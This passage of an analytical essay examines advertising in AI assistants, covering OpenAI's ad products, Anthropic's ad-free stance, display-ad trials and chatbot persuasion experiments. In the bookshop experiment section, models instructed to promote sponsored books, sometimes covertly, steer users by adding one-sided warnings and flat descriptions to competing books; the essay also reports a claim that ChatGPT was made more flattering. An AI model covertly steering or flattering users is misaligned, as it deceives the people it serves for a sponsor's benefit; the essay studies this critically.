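The company also used AI to write advertising, with much less success. In one test, covering 13.7 million people, it replaced some of its roughly 2,000 human-written phone notifications with 2.7 million AI-written variants. Sales didn't rise significantly. The purchase rate did, by 3%, but it was so low to begin with that this meant about 48 extra buyers per million people, though only around 40% of the group received the new messages. AI-written titles for Google ads had no significant effect on sales either. Sceptics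 can fairly cite both results against the idea that AI-written ads are especially persuasive. But both tests compared AI-written ads with human-written ones, so neither measures the effect of showing an ad rather than no ad.

The chatbot's results don't transfer to a card under a ChatGPT answer, because people can't ask the card questions. The results are more relevant to ads that people can ask questions, but the shoppers still differed from most people who see an ad. They had already found a product, asked about it themselves, and knew they were talking to the shop.

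Across the experiments, the gains were larger among people who had bought less on the platform before. Fang and colleagues suggest that inexperienced shoppers have more to learn and so benefit most from help. Inexperienced shoppers might also be easier to persuade, which would produce the same sales figures.

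## The view that assistants should carry no ads

A person can oppose ads in assistants even if they believe that a labelled card under an answer persuades no better than a banner. People who hold this view worry less about how the card affects the reader than about how ad revenue affects the company that trains the assistant. They argue that once ads bring in money, the company has a reason to lengthen conversations, get people to reveal more, and move the ads closer to the answer.

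Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published the fullest statement of this position from a company, *Claude is a space to think*, in February 2026. It promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's replies or place products in them. Claude can still compare products or make a purchase when the user asks.

Anthropic grants that other companies might reasonably choose to put ads in their assistants, and that ads people opt in to might avoid some of the problems.

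### Altman's change of position

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once expressed views much like Anthropic's. At a Harvard event in May 2024, he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said that ads put the interests of users and the company at odds, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. He also called ads a "last resort" at that event. Search Engine Land quotes him saying the same year that he liked that people pay for ChatGPT and know that advertisers don't influence the answers.

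He never ruled ads out, though. He had earlier told US legislators that he preferred subscriptions but might run ads, as B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported. He later said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be a net win for users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced its ad test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights links the reversal to leaked internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026, while OpenAI says it needs ads to give more people access. Both explanations are consistent with calling ads a "last resort".

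Altman's old remarks show that OpenAI's competitors didn't just invent the worry about incentives. The remarks are weak evidence that the worry is correct, because he was giving an opinion about a product that didn't exist yet.

### How ads could change answers nobody paid for

Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits. An assistant funded by ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

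The problem is obvious if advertisers can influence the reply, and less direct if the ads are separate. Suppose a company is choosing between two new versions of its model that users rate equally. Version A deals with a user's sleep problem in three replies, while version B takes five because it keeps ending its replies with another question. If one reply in five carries an ad, at $60 per thousand views, A earns 3.6 cents per conversation and B earns 6 cents. Over a million conversations, that is $36,000 against $60,000, so the company releases B.

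Ads have made the answers longer in this example, even though no advertiser has changed an answer and the system that picks the ads is still separate from the model that writes the replies. If the company gives everyone the same model, people who pay to avoid ads get the longer answers too. A test that compared replies with and without an ad would find no difference, because both would come from version B.

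The argument starts from the fact that a company selling ads by the view earns more when people see more of them. The claim that the company would choose B is a prediction. Choosing B wouldn't clearly break OpenAI's promise of independent answers, but it would break OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that such promises will last. She left on 9 February 2026, the day the ad test began, after two years working on safety policies and on how models were built and priced, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarizes her claim that OpenAI already optimizes for engagement and has made ChatGPT more flattering despite internal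 warnings.

If she is right, the promise about time spent was doubtful from the start. But ChatGPT had no ads while she worked there, so her claim also suggests that a company can chase engagement without ads.

### Don't subscriptions reward engagement too?

They do, since people who use a product a lot are more likely to keep paying for it. The two incentives can be compared by asking what one additional reply is worth to the company:

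$$\text{with ads: } q\,v - k \qquad\qquad \text{with subscriptions: } \Delta r\, s - k$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the reply carries an ad, $v$ is what the ad earns, and $k$ is the cost of computing the reply. For subscriptions, $s$ is the fee and $\Delta r$ is how much the reply raises the chance that the user renews. With the figures above, $qv$ is 1.2 cents. With a $20 fee and a 0.05 percentage point increase in the chance of renewal, $\Delta r\,s$ is 1 cent. The renewal figure is invented, but it shows that the two incentives could easily be of similar size.

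Subscription and ad revenue change differently as use grows. Someone who already relies on the assistant every day will probably renew whether or not a conversation runs to another reply, so for a subscription company that reply is mostly a cost. An ad in it would still earn money. But subscription companies can profit from heavy use in other ways, such as selling a more expensive plan to people who reach a usage limit, and companies that charge businesses by usage also earn more from longer replies.

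Selling ads by the click weakens the incentive to prolong conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI said that most ChatGPT campaigns now used bids per click or bids aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Under such bids, two more replies about a user's stress earn nothing unless they lead to a click, though a reply that turns the conversation to mattresses might earn something. In June AdExchanger reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wants people to judge the company's ads by whether they help users get things done. This is a better goal than time spent, but a company paid for purchases has a reason to see buying something as the way to help users.

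The strongest form of the incentive argument concerns the subject of the conversation more than its length. A subscription company wants a man with insomnia to come back, but it matters little to the company whether he buys a mattress or stops drinking coffee at night, whereas an ad-funded company earns more if he wants the mattress.

### More disclosures

The more information an ad system has about someone, the better it can choose an ad. Opponents of ads in assistants therefore predict that ad-funded assistants will encourage people to reveal more than they need to. This would be hard to spot, because a question such as "What kind of mattress do you have?" could help the assistant give good advice, choose an ad, or both.

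Hitzig's concern about what people have already told ChatGPT does not depend on such a prediction. She argues that people told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no "ulterior agenda". Using those conversations to choose ads would change the terms after people had shared the information.

OpenAI promises that advertisers never see the conversations, which limits what advertisers can learn but not what OpenAI can. Samantha Jacobson, who runs its monetization partnerships, said in October that knowing who a person is matters less than it used to, and that what the person is trying to do at that moment matters more, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the good of humanity*. That could mean less reliance on profiles of people's families and possessions, but it also makes the conversation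 itself more valuable commercially.

### Ads closer to the answer

Anthropic bases its prediction about drift on the history of ad-supported products, where it says advertising tends to spread as revenue targets come to depend on it. Hitzig expected the first ChatGPT ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones wouldn't. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which gradually weakened its early promises about data. Digiday adds that Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, and that data on up to 87 million people later reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

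These cases are good reasons to distrust a company's promises about data. They are less useful for predicting whether a company will sell influence over its answers, because neither involves advertisers paying to change unpaid results, and because people remember these cases for the promises that failed.

ChatGPT's own record is short but more relevant. Marketing Brew reported that by October 2026, OpenAI was testing several ads in some replies and planning image ads for people generating pictures. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* reports that OpenAI also writes a short introduction to every ad and may rewrite headlines to suit the conversation.

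OpenAI's loosening of its rules on sensitive topics looks like an early case of what Hitzig predicted. But OpenAI introduced the original ban as a rule for the test period and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. The things it said would "always remain true" were independent answers, private conversations and user control. No public evidence shows that it has let an advertiser change an answer, so the most serious part of the prediction remains unconfirmed.

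### What "more native" has meant so far

In its August post, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Asad Awan, who runs its ad business, had earlier told the newsletter AI Ad Economy that he wanted ads to be "very native" in both experience and ranking. "Native" can describe an ad that makes good use of a chat or one that blends into its surroundings, like the native ads that concern the FTC. The wording shows that OpenAI doesn't regard the card as the final format, but it doesn't show that the company plans to sell space inside its answers.

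The first such format came two weeks later, on 16 September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* describes how clicking an ad's "Chat with us" button opens a separate, branded chat inside ChatGPT. The furniture retailer Wayfair was among the first to try it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told investors that month that the existing cards were a "basic starting point".

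If Corvane bought one of these, the cyclist would get the same answer about jackets as before, with the same card below it. But she could click the card and tell Corvane's agent that $115 is too much, and the agent could reply. Corvane's instructions and OpenAI's limits would determine whether the agent pushed the jacket or only described it. A separate ad can therefore now lead to active promotion, though an important safeguard is that she has chosen to talk to the seller and knows whose agent it is.

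In November OpenAI added a free version, called a business agent, which users can reach through ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that the paid and free versions should use the same agent. OpenAI builds it from a company's instructions and product list. OpenAI keeps the transcripts, and the company sees only the themes of the conversations. OpenAI has therefore kept its privacy promise in this case, but it has also put a seller in ChatGPT that can argue back. This somewhat supports the prediction that ads will become more conversational, but it doesn't support the prediction that the assistant's own answers will be for sale.

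### Perplexity's retreat

Perplexity, an AI search company, had already tried labelled ads and given up on them. It introduced them in November 2024 and said they didn't influence its answers. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*, the Financial Times reported on 17 February 2026 that Perplexity had begun phasing out the ads in 2025 and had no plans for more. One executive worried that ads would make users "suspicious of everything", according to Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI*.

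There is good evidence for Perplexity's retreat from ads, but not that it will be permanent. TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) describes a temporary halt, and Campaign Asia reports that the wind-down will be completed at the end of 2026. These articles all rely on the same Financial Times report, so their agreement on the main point adds little evidence.

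Perplexity's motive is also uncertain. It had stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while struggling to make money from AI search, according to the research firm EMARKETER, and the executive it hired to run ads had left within nine months. Most of its revenue came from subscriptions. A company with a small, disappointing ad business loses little by closing it and can gain some goodwill by citing trust. Perplexity's experience shows that a company can drop ads that earn little, which is much easier than dropping ads that earn a lot.

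### Who pays for an assistant without ads

Anthropic promoted its decision with Super Bowl commercials in which a therapist and a fitness trainer, standing in for AI assistants, break off their advice to sell something. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic's 'Dishonest' and 'Authoritarian' Super Bowl Ads* reported that Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". He had a point about the format, since the commercials showed assistants promoting products themselves, while OpenAI was about to launch ads on separate cards. Anthropic's essay, unlike its commercials, addresses separate cards.

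Altman's broader answer is that subscriptions serve the wealthy. Jacobson similarly said that not everyone will be able to pay for ChatGPT. This is the most serious objection to banning ads, because having a worse assistant, or none, also harms people who can't pay. It applies less well to Anthropic, which offers a free version of Claude without ads and earns its money from business contracts as well as subscriptions.

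Still, a free version is harder to support with more than a billion weekly users, as ChatGPT has, and ads don't yet pay for much of the cost. OpenAI put its ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, or at most about a dollar a year per weekly user. The access argument therefore depends on ads earning far more in the future, and the more they earn, the harder it will be for OpenAI to give up revenue to protect its principles.

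Hitzig criticizes OpenAI's plan but doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves. She rejects the idea that companies must either run ads or exclude people who can't pay. Her alternatives include funding free access with revenue from business customers, giving independent bodies real power over how companies use people's data, and having cooperatives control that data. The last two could also restrain an assistant that carries ads.

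Anthropic benefits commercially from its position. Claude's downloads rose from about 63,000 a day in January to a peak of about 225,000 in February, and its daily users rose 11% after the Super Bowl, according to estimates cited by AdExchanger. The estimates only compare one period with another, so the commercials may not have caused the whole increase. The commercial benefit doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong. Altman also stood to gain in 2024, when he praised ad-free answers while selling subscriptions.

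A promise to stay ad-free is subject to the same financial pressure as a promise to keep ads separate. Anthropic says it will be open about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its decision, but that doesn't commit it to staying ad-free. Altman called ads a "last resort" about twenty months before OpenAI announced them.

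## How much display ads change what people buy

In two large sets of randomized trials, the typical display campaign raised purchases, sign-ups and similar actions by about 5% to 8% among the people it reached. Few people buy any particular product in a given month, so an increase of that size can mean only two extra buyers per 10,000 people. Results varied widely, though, and some campaigns did many times better.

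Lift in these trials is the percentage increase over what would have happened without the ad, so a rise in the purchase rate from 1.0% to 1.1% is a lift of 10%.

### Trials on ordinary websites

*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 trials that advertisers ran on Google's display network, which covers about two million websites. The trials took place between June and September 2015 and averaged 4 million people each. Google randomly assigned 70% of users to a group that could see the ads and 30% to a group that couldn't.

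Most people in either group would never have seen the ad, and including them would add noise that would make its effect hard to detect. For users in both groups, Google therefore simulated the auction for each ad space as if the advertiser were bidding, and recorded who would have been shown the ad. The researchers compared only those people. The comparison was still randomized because the simulation worked the same way for both groups.

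| Outcome | Trials | Median lift | Middle 80% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the advertiser's site | 347 | 16.6% | −1% to over 210% |
| Conversions | 184 | 8.1% | −9% to 83% |

A conversion in these results could be a purchase, a sign-up or a search for the nearest shop. Only 53 of the 184 conversion results were significantly positive, but chance alone would have produced about five. This is strong evidence that display ads have at least some effect.

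A campaign that raised site visits by 10% typically raised conversions by only 5.1%, because the extra visitors were less likely to buy than the people who would have come anyway. The effects also tended to end with the campaign. Among 89 campaigns that seemed to work while they ran, the median one attracted no additional visitors over the next four weeks, although the average was a further 6%.

These figures may be somewhat too low, because Google tracked browsers instead of people and would have missed someone who saw an ad on her phone and bought on her laptop. They also leave out purchases in shops. *When Less Is More* reports a trial that included those purchases, run on 3 million Yahoo! users who had bought from a particular retailer before. In that trial, display ads raised users' combined online and in-store spending by 3.6%.

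Another trial tested retargeting, which means showing a shop's ads to people who have already visited its site. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer found that one online retailer's retargeting campaign raised visits by 17% and purchases by 11%. This is a useful comparison for an ad card in a chat, since both kinds of ad reach people who have already shown some interest.

### Why a clear result takes more than a million people

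Trials with millions of people often end without a clear answer because spending varies so much from person to person. Lewis and Rao (2013) explain this in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, using 25 trials by large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, people spent an average of $7 with the retailer over two weeks. Most spent nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) was $75, more than ten times the average.

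Suppose the standard deviation of spending, $\sigma$, is ten times the average, or $70, and an advertiser wants to detect a 5% increase in spending, $\Delta$, which is 35 cents per person. The number of people needed in each group, $N$, follows in four steps.

1. Even if the ad does nothing, the two groups' averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$.
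2. By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss it. For 80% of trials to detect it, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in total.
4. Setting $\Delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula:

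$$N = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The ratio $\sigma/\Delta$ is 70 ÷ 0.35 = 200, and its square is 40,000. The square of 2.80 is 7.84, so $N$ = 2 × 7.84 × 40,000 = 627,200 people in each group, or about 1.25 million in total. With Lewis and Rao's actual figure of $75, $N$ would be 720,000.

A trial of that size can only show that the ad had some effect. In Lewis and Rao's example, the campaign costs 14 cents per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so the campaign needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even. Extra sales of 35 cents give a 25% return. To distinguish that return from breaking even, the trial has to detect a difference of 7 cents, a fifth of the original 35. Because the required sample grows with the square of that ratio, the trial needs 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group.

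Few advertisers can run a trial that big. Lewis and Rao (2015) report in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* that the median confidence interval for the return in their trials was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an interval from −40% to 60%, for example, could not tell whether it had lost much of its money or made an excellent investment. Johnson (2023) calls the effects of display ads "tiny" in *Inferno*, a guide to running such trials.

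Experiments on chatbots can use far fewer people if they ask everyone to choose a product and the effect is large. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who pick a sponsored item takes about 290 people in each group. A trial of that size could show that a chatbot sways choices among the products on offer, but it would have almost no chance of detecting a 5% change in what people spend at a shop.

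### People who see an ad would often have bought anyway

Advertisers have records on huge numbers of people who saw their ads and people who didn't, but comparing the two groups without running a trial is subject to selection bias. The people who see an ad differ from those who don't in ways that affect what they buy. Ad systems target people who are likely to respond, and people who spend more time online see more ads and buy more online, whether or not the ads work.

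Suppose 1.05% of the people who saw a Corvane ad bought the jacket, and 1.0% would have bought it anyway. The ad raised sales among them by 5%. But if only 0.5% of the people who didn't see the ad bought the jacket, comparing the two groups would make it seem that the ad had more than doubled sales.

Lewis and Rao argue that the bias can be far larger than the effect. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings in $30 of profit, it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. They say that if the targeted people were already 10% more likely to buy, the bias would be 600 times the ad's effect. That figure is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which would require very precise targeting. If 1% of people normally buy and 1.1% of the targeted group would buy without the ad, the bias is six times the effect, which is still enough to make a comparison useless.

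Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data could remove this bias. They used 563 Facebook experiments from November 2019 to March 2020, which gave 663 comparisons between a group eligible for an ad and a control group. The median comparison covered 7.4 million people over 30 days. When the advertiser won an auction to reach someone in the control group, Facebook showed that person the runner-up's ad, the one they would have seen without the campaign.

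The researchers then ignored the control groups and tried to reproduce the experiments' results by comparing people who had seen the ad with similar people who hadn't. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond. One method grouped people by their predicted chance of seeing the ad, then compared purchases within each group between those who had seen it and those who hadn't. The other, double machine learning, also predicted how likely each person was to buy and used both predictions to correct the estimate.

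| Outcome | Median lift in the randomized trials | Double machine learning | Matching similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase or registration | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The version that Gordon and colleagues published in 2023 gives slightly different medians for the randomized trials: 28%, 19% and 6%.

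An advertiser can't correct these estimates by dividing them by five, because the errors go in both directions. In one group of campaigns, purchases and other final steps rose by a median of 3.7%, while the machine-learning estimates had a median of −7%, and individual estimates were often much further off. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook doesn't keep a full record of each auction, so nobody can reconstruct exactly why one person saw the ad and another didn't.

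The errors tended to be larger when a campaign targeted people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and when more people would have bought without the ad. The cyclist who asks an assistant which jacket to get is also close to buying, so comparisons without a random control group are likely to be at least as misleading for chat ads. The click and view reports that advertisers get are cruder than the methods that failed here.

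The advertisers in the Facebook trials chose to experiment, so they may not be typical. The sample also included only outcomes with at least 5,000 conversions among people eligible for the ad, which favours large campaigns and perhaps successful ones. One of the three researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

### Banner blindness

These effects are small partly because many people never look at the ads. Readers learn to ignore anything on a page that looks like an ad or sits where ads usually appear, a habit called banner blindness. Lewis and Rao point out that advertisers pay for ads that reach the screen, whether or not anyone notices them.

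The trials therefore measure attention and persuasion together. Suppose a banner leads to two extra purchases per 10,000 people who had it on their screens, but only one in ten of them noticed it. That is two extra purchases per 1,000 people who noticed it. A chat ad that everyone read could then sell ten times as much as the banner without being any better at changing a reader's mind.

Promoting a product inside an answer could have this advantage, but people may learn to ignore an ad card below a reply, as they learned to ignore ads at the edges of web pages.

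### Search ads as a second yardstick

Sellers and journalists often compare ads in assistants to search ads because both reach people who have just typed what they want. This is also why search ads get many more clicks per view than banner ads.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports the best-known test of whether search ads cause sales. In a series of large experiments, the online marketplace eBay stopped buying some of its search ads. Ads on searches that included eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who searches for "eBay shoes" is already trying to reach eBay, and can click the free link below if the paid one disappears.

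On other searches, the ads won sales from new and infrequent customers. But eBay spent most of the money on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought anyway, so the ads lost money on average. The true returns were a fraction of what eBay would have estimated without an experiment.

If a cyclist asks a chatbot whether the Corvane jacket is any good, a Corvane ad beneath the reply is like a search ad shown to someone who typed in the brand's name, and Corvane may be paying for a customer it already had. If she asks about rain jackets in general, the ad could introduce her to a brand she didn't know.

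eBay's losses may not apply to a company like Corvane, because almost everyone had already heard of eBay. Lewis and Rao similarly caution that their own results may not hold for small firms or new products. Search ads have worked elsewhere, too. Johnson and colleagues cite experiments with restaurant ads on a search platform whose effects lasted much longer than those of the display ads they studied.

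### What a conversational ad has to beat

| Measure | Typical result for a display campaign |
|---|---|
| Clicks | Around 1 per 1,000 views, as a rough rule of thumb |
| Visits to a site or product page | 17% to 29% more than without the ad |
| Purchases and similar actions | 5% to 8% more than without the ad |

The click figure varies several-fold with the ad's format and placement. Search ads commonly get a few clicks per hundred views. The other two rows use the medians from the Google and Facebook trials, which are six to eleven years old, and ad systems have changed since.

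Display campaigns vary so much in their effect that comparing one successful chat campaign with an average display campaign could show a large difference even if the two formats work equally well. In the most successful tenth of the Facebook comparisons, the median lift in purchases and other final steps was 147%, while in the bottom three-tenths it was 1% or less.

A more expensive ad also needs a larger effect to pay for itself. The median lift in final steps on Facebook corresponded to about two extra buyers per 10,000 people who saw the ad. Each person saw it about four times, so there was roughly one extra purchase for every 22,000 views. At $3 per thousand views, which Lewis and Rao describe as a mid-range price for a display ad, each extra purchase costs the advertiser about $65. At ChatGPT's maximum bid of $60 per thousand views, an ad with the same effect per view would cost about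 $1,300 per extra purchase. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different campaigns.

A chat ad could meet that standard without being any more persuasive, if it reaches people who are much closer to buying. Suppose 10% of cyclists who ask an assistant about rain jackets would buy a Corvane without seeing an ad, and a chat ad raises that to 10.5%. That is a 5% increase, the same as for the typical Facebook campaign, but it produces 50 extra buyers per 10,000 people instead of two. Corvane could therefore reasonably pay 25 times as much for each person who sees the ad.

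## Experiments on steering purchases with a chatbot

In several recent experiments, people chose a product with a chatbot's help and had some money at stake in the choice. Telling the chatbot to promote a particular product changed many choices, while having it list the product first without promoting it changed few, if any.

Werner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chatbot could steer consumers without their noticing. Salvi and colleagues describe such early experiments as limited to simple choices between two options or constrained laboratory settings. Their own experiment, published in April 2026, was more like ordinary online shopping.

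### The bookshop experiment

The 2,012 participants were Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40 and picked one to receive afterwards.

Software picked the sponsored fifth of the books at random, and no publisher had paid for the promotion. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, so any consistent departure from the 20% expected by chance is an effect of the promotion.

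There were five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

- **Search with placement:** a search page listed ten books at a time, with two unlabelled sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Active promotion:** the screen was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
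- **Labelled promotion:** the chatbot had the same aim, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden promotion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each person in a chat condition talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B.

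| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active promotion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled promotion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
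| Hidden promotion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The detection score for each condition is the average score of everyone in it. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

The labelled and hidden conditions ran in February 2026, two weeks after the other three, so comparing them with ordinary active promotion means comparing two separately recruited samples. This probably matters little because the recruitment method was the same, but it makes the result on labels slightly less reliable than the rest.

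### Separating the chat from the sales pitch

The share who chose a sponsored book under active promotion can be split into four parts:

$$61.2 = 20.0 + 2.4 + 4.4 + 34.4$$

People would choose some sponsored books by chance. Putting those books at the top of a search page added 2.4 percentage points to that baseline, moving from the search page to a chat added 4.4, and telling the model to persuade added 34.4. The instruction to persuade accounts for more than four-fifths of the total increase.

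The 95% confidence interval for the 34.4-point difference runs from 25.4 to 43.3, so the instruction clearly had a large effect. The interval for the 4.4-point difference runs from −3.9 to 12.7, so the chat may have added nothing. The search page also showed ten books at a time while the chat showed five, so the 4.4-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

The chat format could still have an effect worth an advertiser's money. An extra 4.4 points on 22.4 is a relative increase of 20%, while a typical display campaign raises purchases by only 5% to 8%. Reliably detecting a 5% increase in sponsored choices, from 22.4% to 23.5%, would take about 22,000 people in each group, and this experiment had about 400. The experiment shows that the format matters far less than the sales pitch, but it was too small to show whether the format gives advertisers a small advantage.

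### Why the results favour the weaker claim

The bookshop experiment can't confirm the strong claim that any ad in a chat persuades more than a banner, because none of the conditions included a separate ad in the chat or a banner on the search page. The experiment instead compared the chatbot's sales pitch with placement at the top of a list.

That is a fairly easy comparison for the chatbot. The sponsored books on the search page had no slogan or special picture, and their position raised the share of people who chose them by an amount that could be due to chance. A banner for one of the books might have done worse, because people ignore banners, or better, because a banner can carry a sales message.

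The weaker claim, that a model told to sell can sway many people's choices, has much better support and held for all five models. Under active promotion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, though, the differences between models weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

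Claude's result is surprising because it was one of the models least likely to favour the sponsor in the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues. But those tests used a mild request and a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, while this experiment used an explicit instruction and books that all cost $10 or less. A model that tends not to promote expensive products may still be effective at selling when the purchase looks harmless.

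### Playing down the alternatives

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven techniques and had three language models check every book description for each one. They counted a technique as present only if all three models agreed.

When the models actively promoted sponsored books, they praised almost every one enthusiastically. They were also far more likely to connect sponsored books with what the person had said they liked. Outright false claims were rare, and only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of the others.

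For unsponsored books, by contrast, the models often added a caveat or warning, or wrote a flat description that gave no reason to read the book. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one.

These two ways of playing down the alternatives predicted success best. A conversation in which the model warned people off every unsponsored book and none of the sponsored ones was 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than a similar conversation without such one-sided warnings. The corresponding difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for linking the book to the person's tastes. Praise had no significant association with success.

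The models praised nearly every sponsored book, leaving hardly any conversations without praise for comparison, so the results don't show that praise is useless. The models also chose their own techniques, so the associations may not be causal. For example, a model may have been more likely to warn people off a book when they already seemed unsure about it.

Still, the result points to an advantage that chatbots have over banners. A Corvane banner can praise the Corvane jacket and even criticize a competitor, but it can't rewrite the page's description of the competitor's jacket. An assistant promoting Corvane can tell the cyclist that the other jacket is decent but that some riders find it clammy, and she would probably read that as honest advice.

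### Noticing the promotion, and the effect of labels

Most people who missed the promotion did not suspect bias. Under active promotion, only 22.3% said they had noticed bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. In the two placement conditions, the few who said they had noticed bias were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books.

Instructing the chatbot to hide the promotion made it harder to detect but also less persuasive. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Since 20% would be expected to choose one by chance, the effect fell by half, from 41.2 to 20.7 percentage points. The detection score also fell by about half, from 17.9% to 9.5%.

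The label and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 15.2-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. A 15-point drop would remove more than a third of the promotion's effect, but the chatbot would still produce far more sponsored choices than placement alone.

Only 39.9% of people in the labelled condition said they had noticed bias, even though all of them had received a warning. Some of the others probably saw the labels, but may have taken them as ordinary advertising and not thought of the chatbot's advice as biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without applying it to the chatbot's recommendations.

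The models' methods of persuasion suggest another explanation. The labels were on the sponsored books, but much of the steering was in the descriptions of the other books. Similarly, the cyclist who sees a "Sponsored" tag on the Corvane jacket has no warning to distrust the lukewarm sentence about its competitor. The models also kept selling the same way when the labels were present, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

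### Would they give up a dollar for the book?

After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. More than 60% took the dollar in every condition, although the books cost $7.40 on average. The share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between conditions.

Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had convinced people, because those who had only gone along with it should have been quicker to take the cash. That inference is reasonable, but the test also shows that most people cared little about the book they had picked, and picking a book from a list is very different from buying it.

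Sales can be roughly estimated by assuming that people who picked a sponsored book were as likely to keep it as everyone else in their condition. On that assumption, about 23 in 100 people under active promotion chose a sponsored book and valued it at more than a dollar, compared with about 7 in 100 under search placement. The chatbot still did about three times as well, but mostly by taking sales from other books, since the total number of people who kept a book didn't rise significantly.

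The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them choose again. Under active promotion, the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points. The researchers call this drop modest, which it is as a share of everyone in the condition, but 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, or about one in six. Under search placement, 10 out of 133 did, or one in thirteen.

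The drop was almost as large in the labelled condition, where people already knew which books were sponsored. The explanation given to participants described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, so some may have reacted more to that description than to the sponsorship.

### A choice with a right answer

The bookshop experiment can't show whether the chatbot's advice left people worse off, because nobody can say which novel a person should have bought. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice in which one option was always worse. The researchers, from the University of Bayreuth in Germany, ran the experiment on Prolific in April and May 2026.

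Participants had 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to put into an index fund each period. They then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees:

- Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 units from each contribution and 3% of the final value.

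If someone invests $x$ units each period, the payout is

$$(x - c)(1 - m)\,G$$

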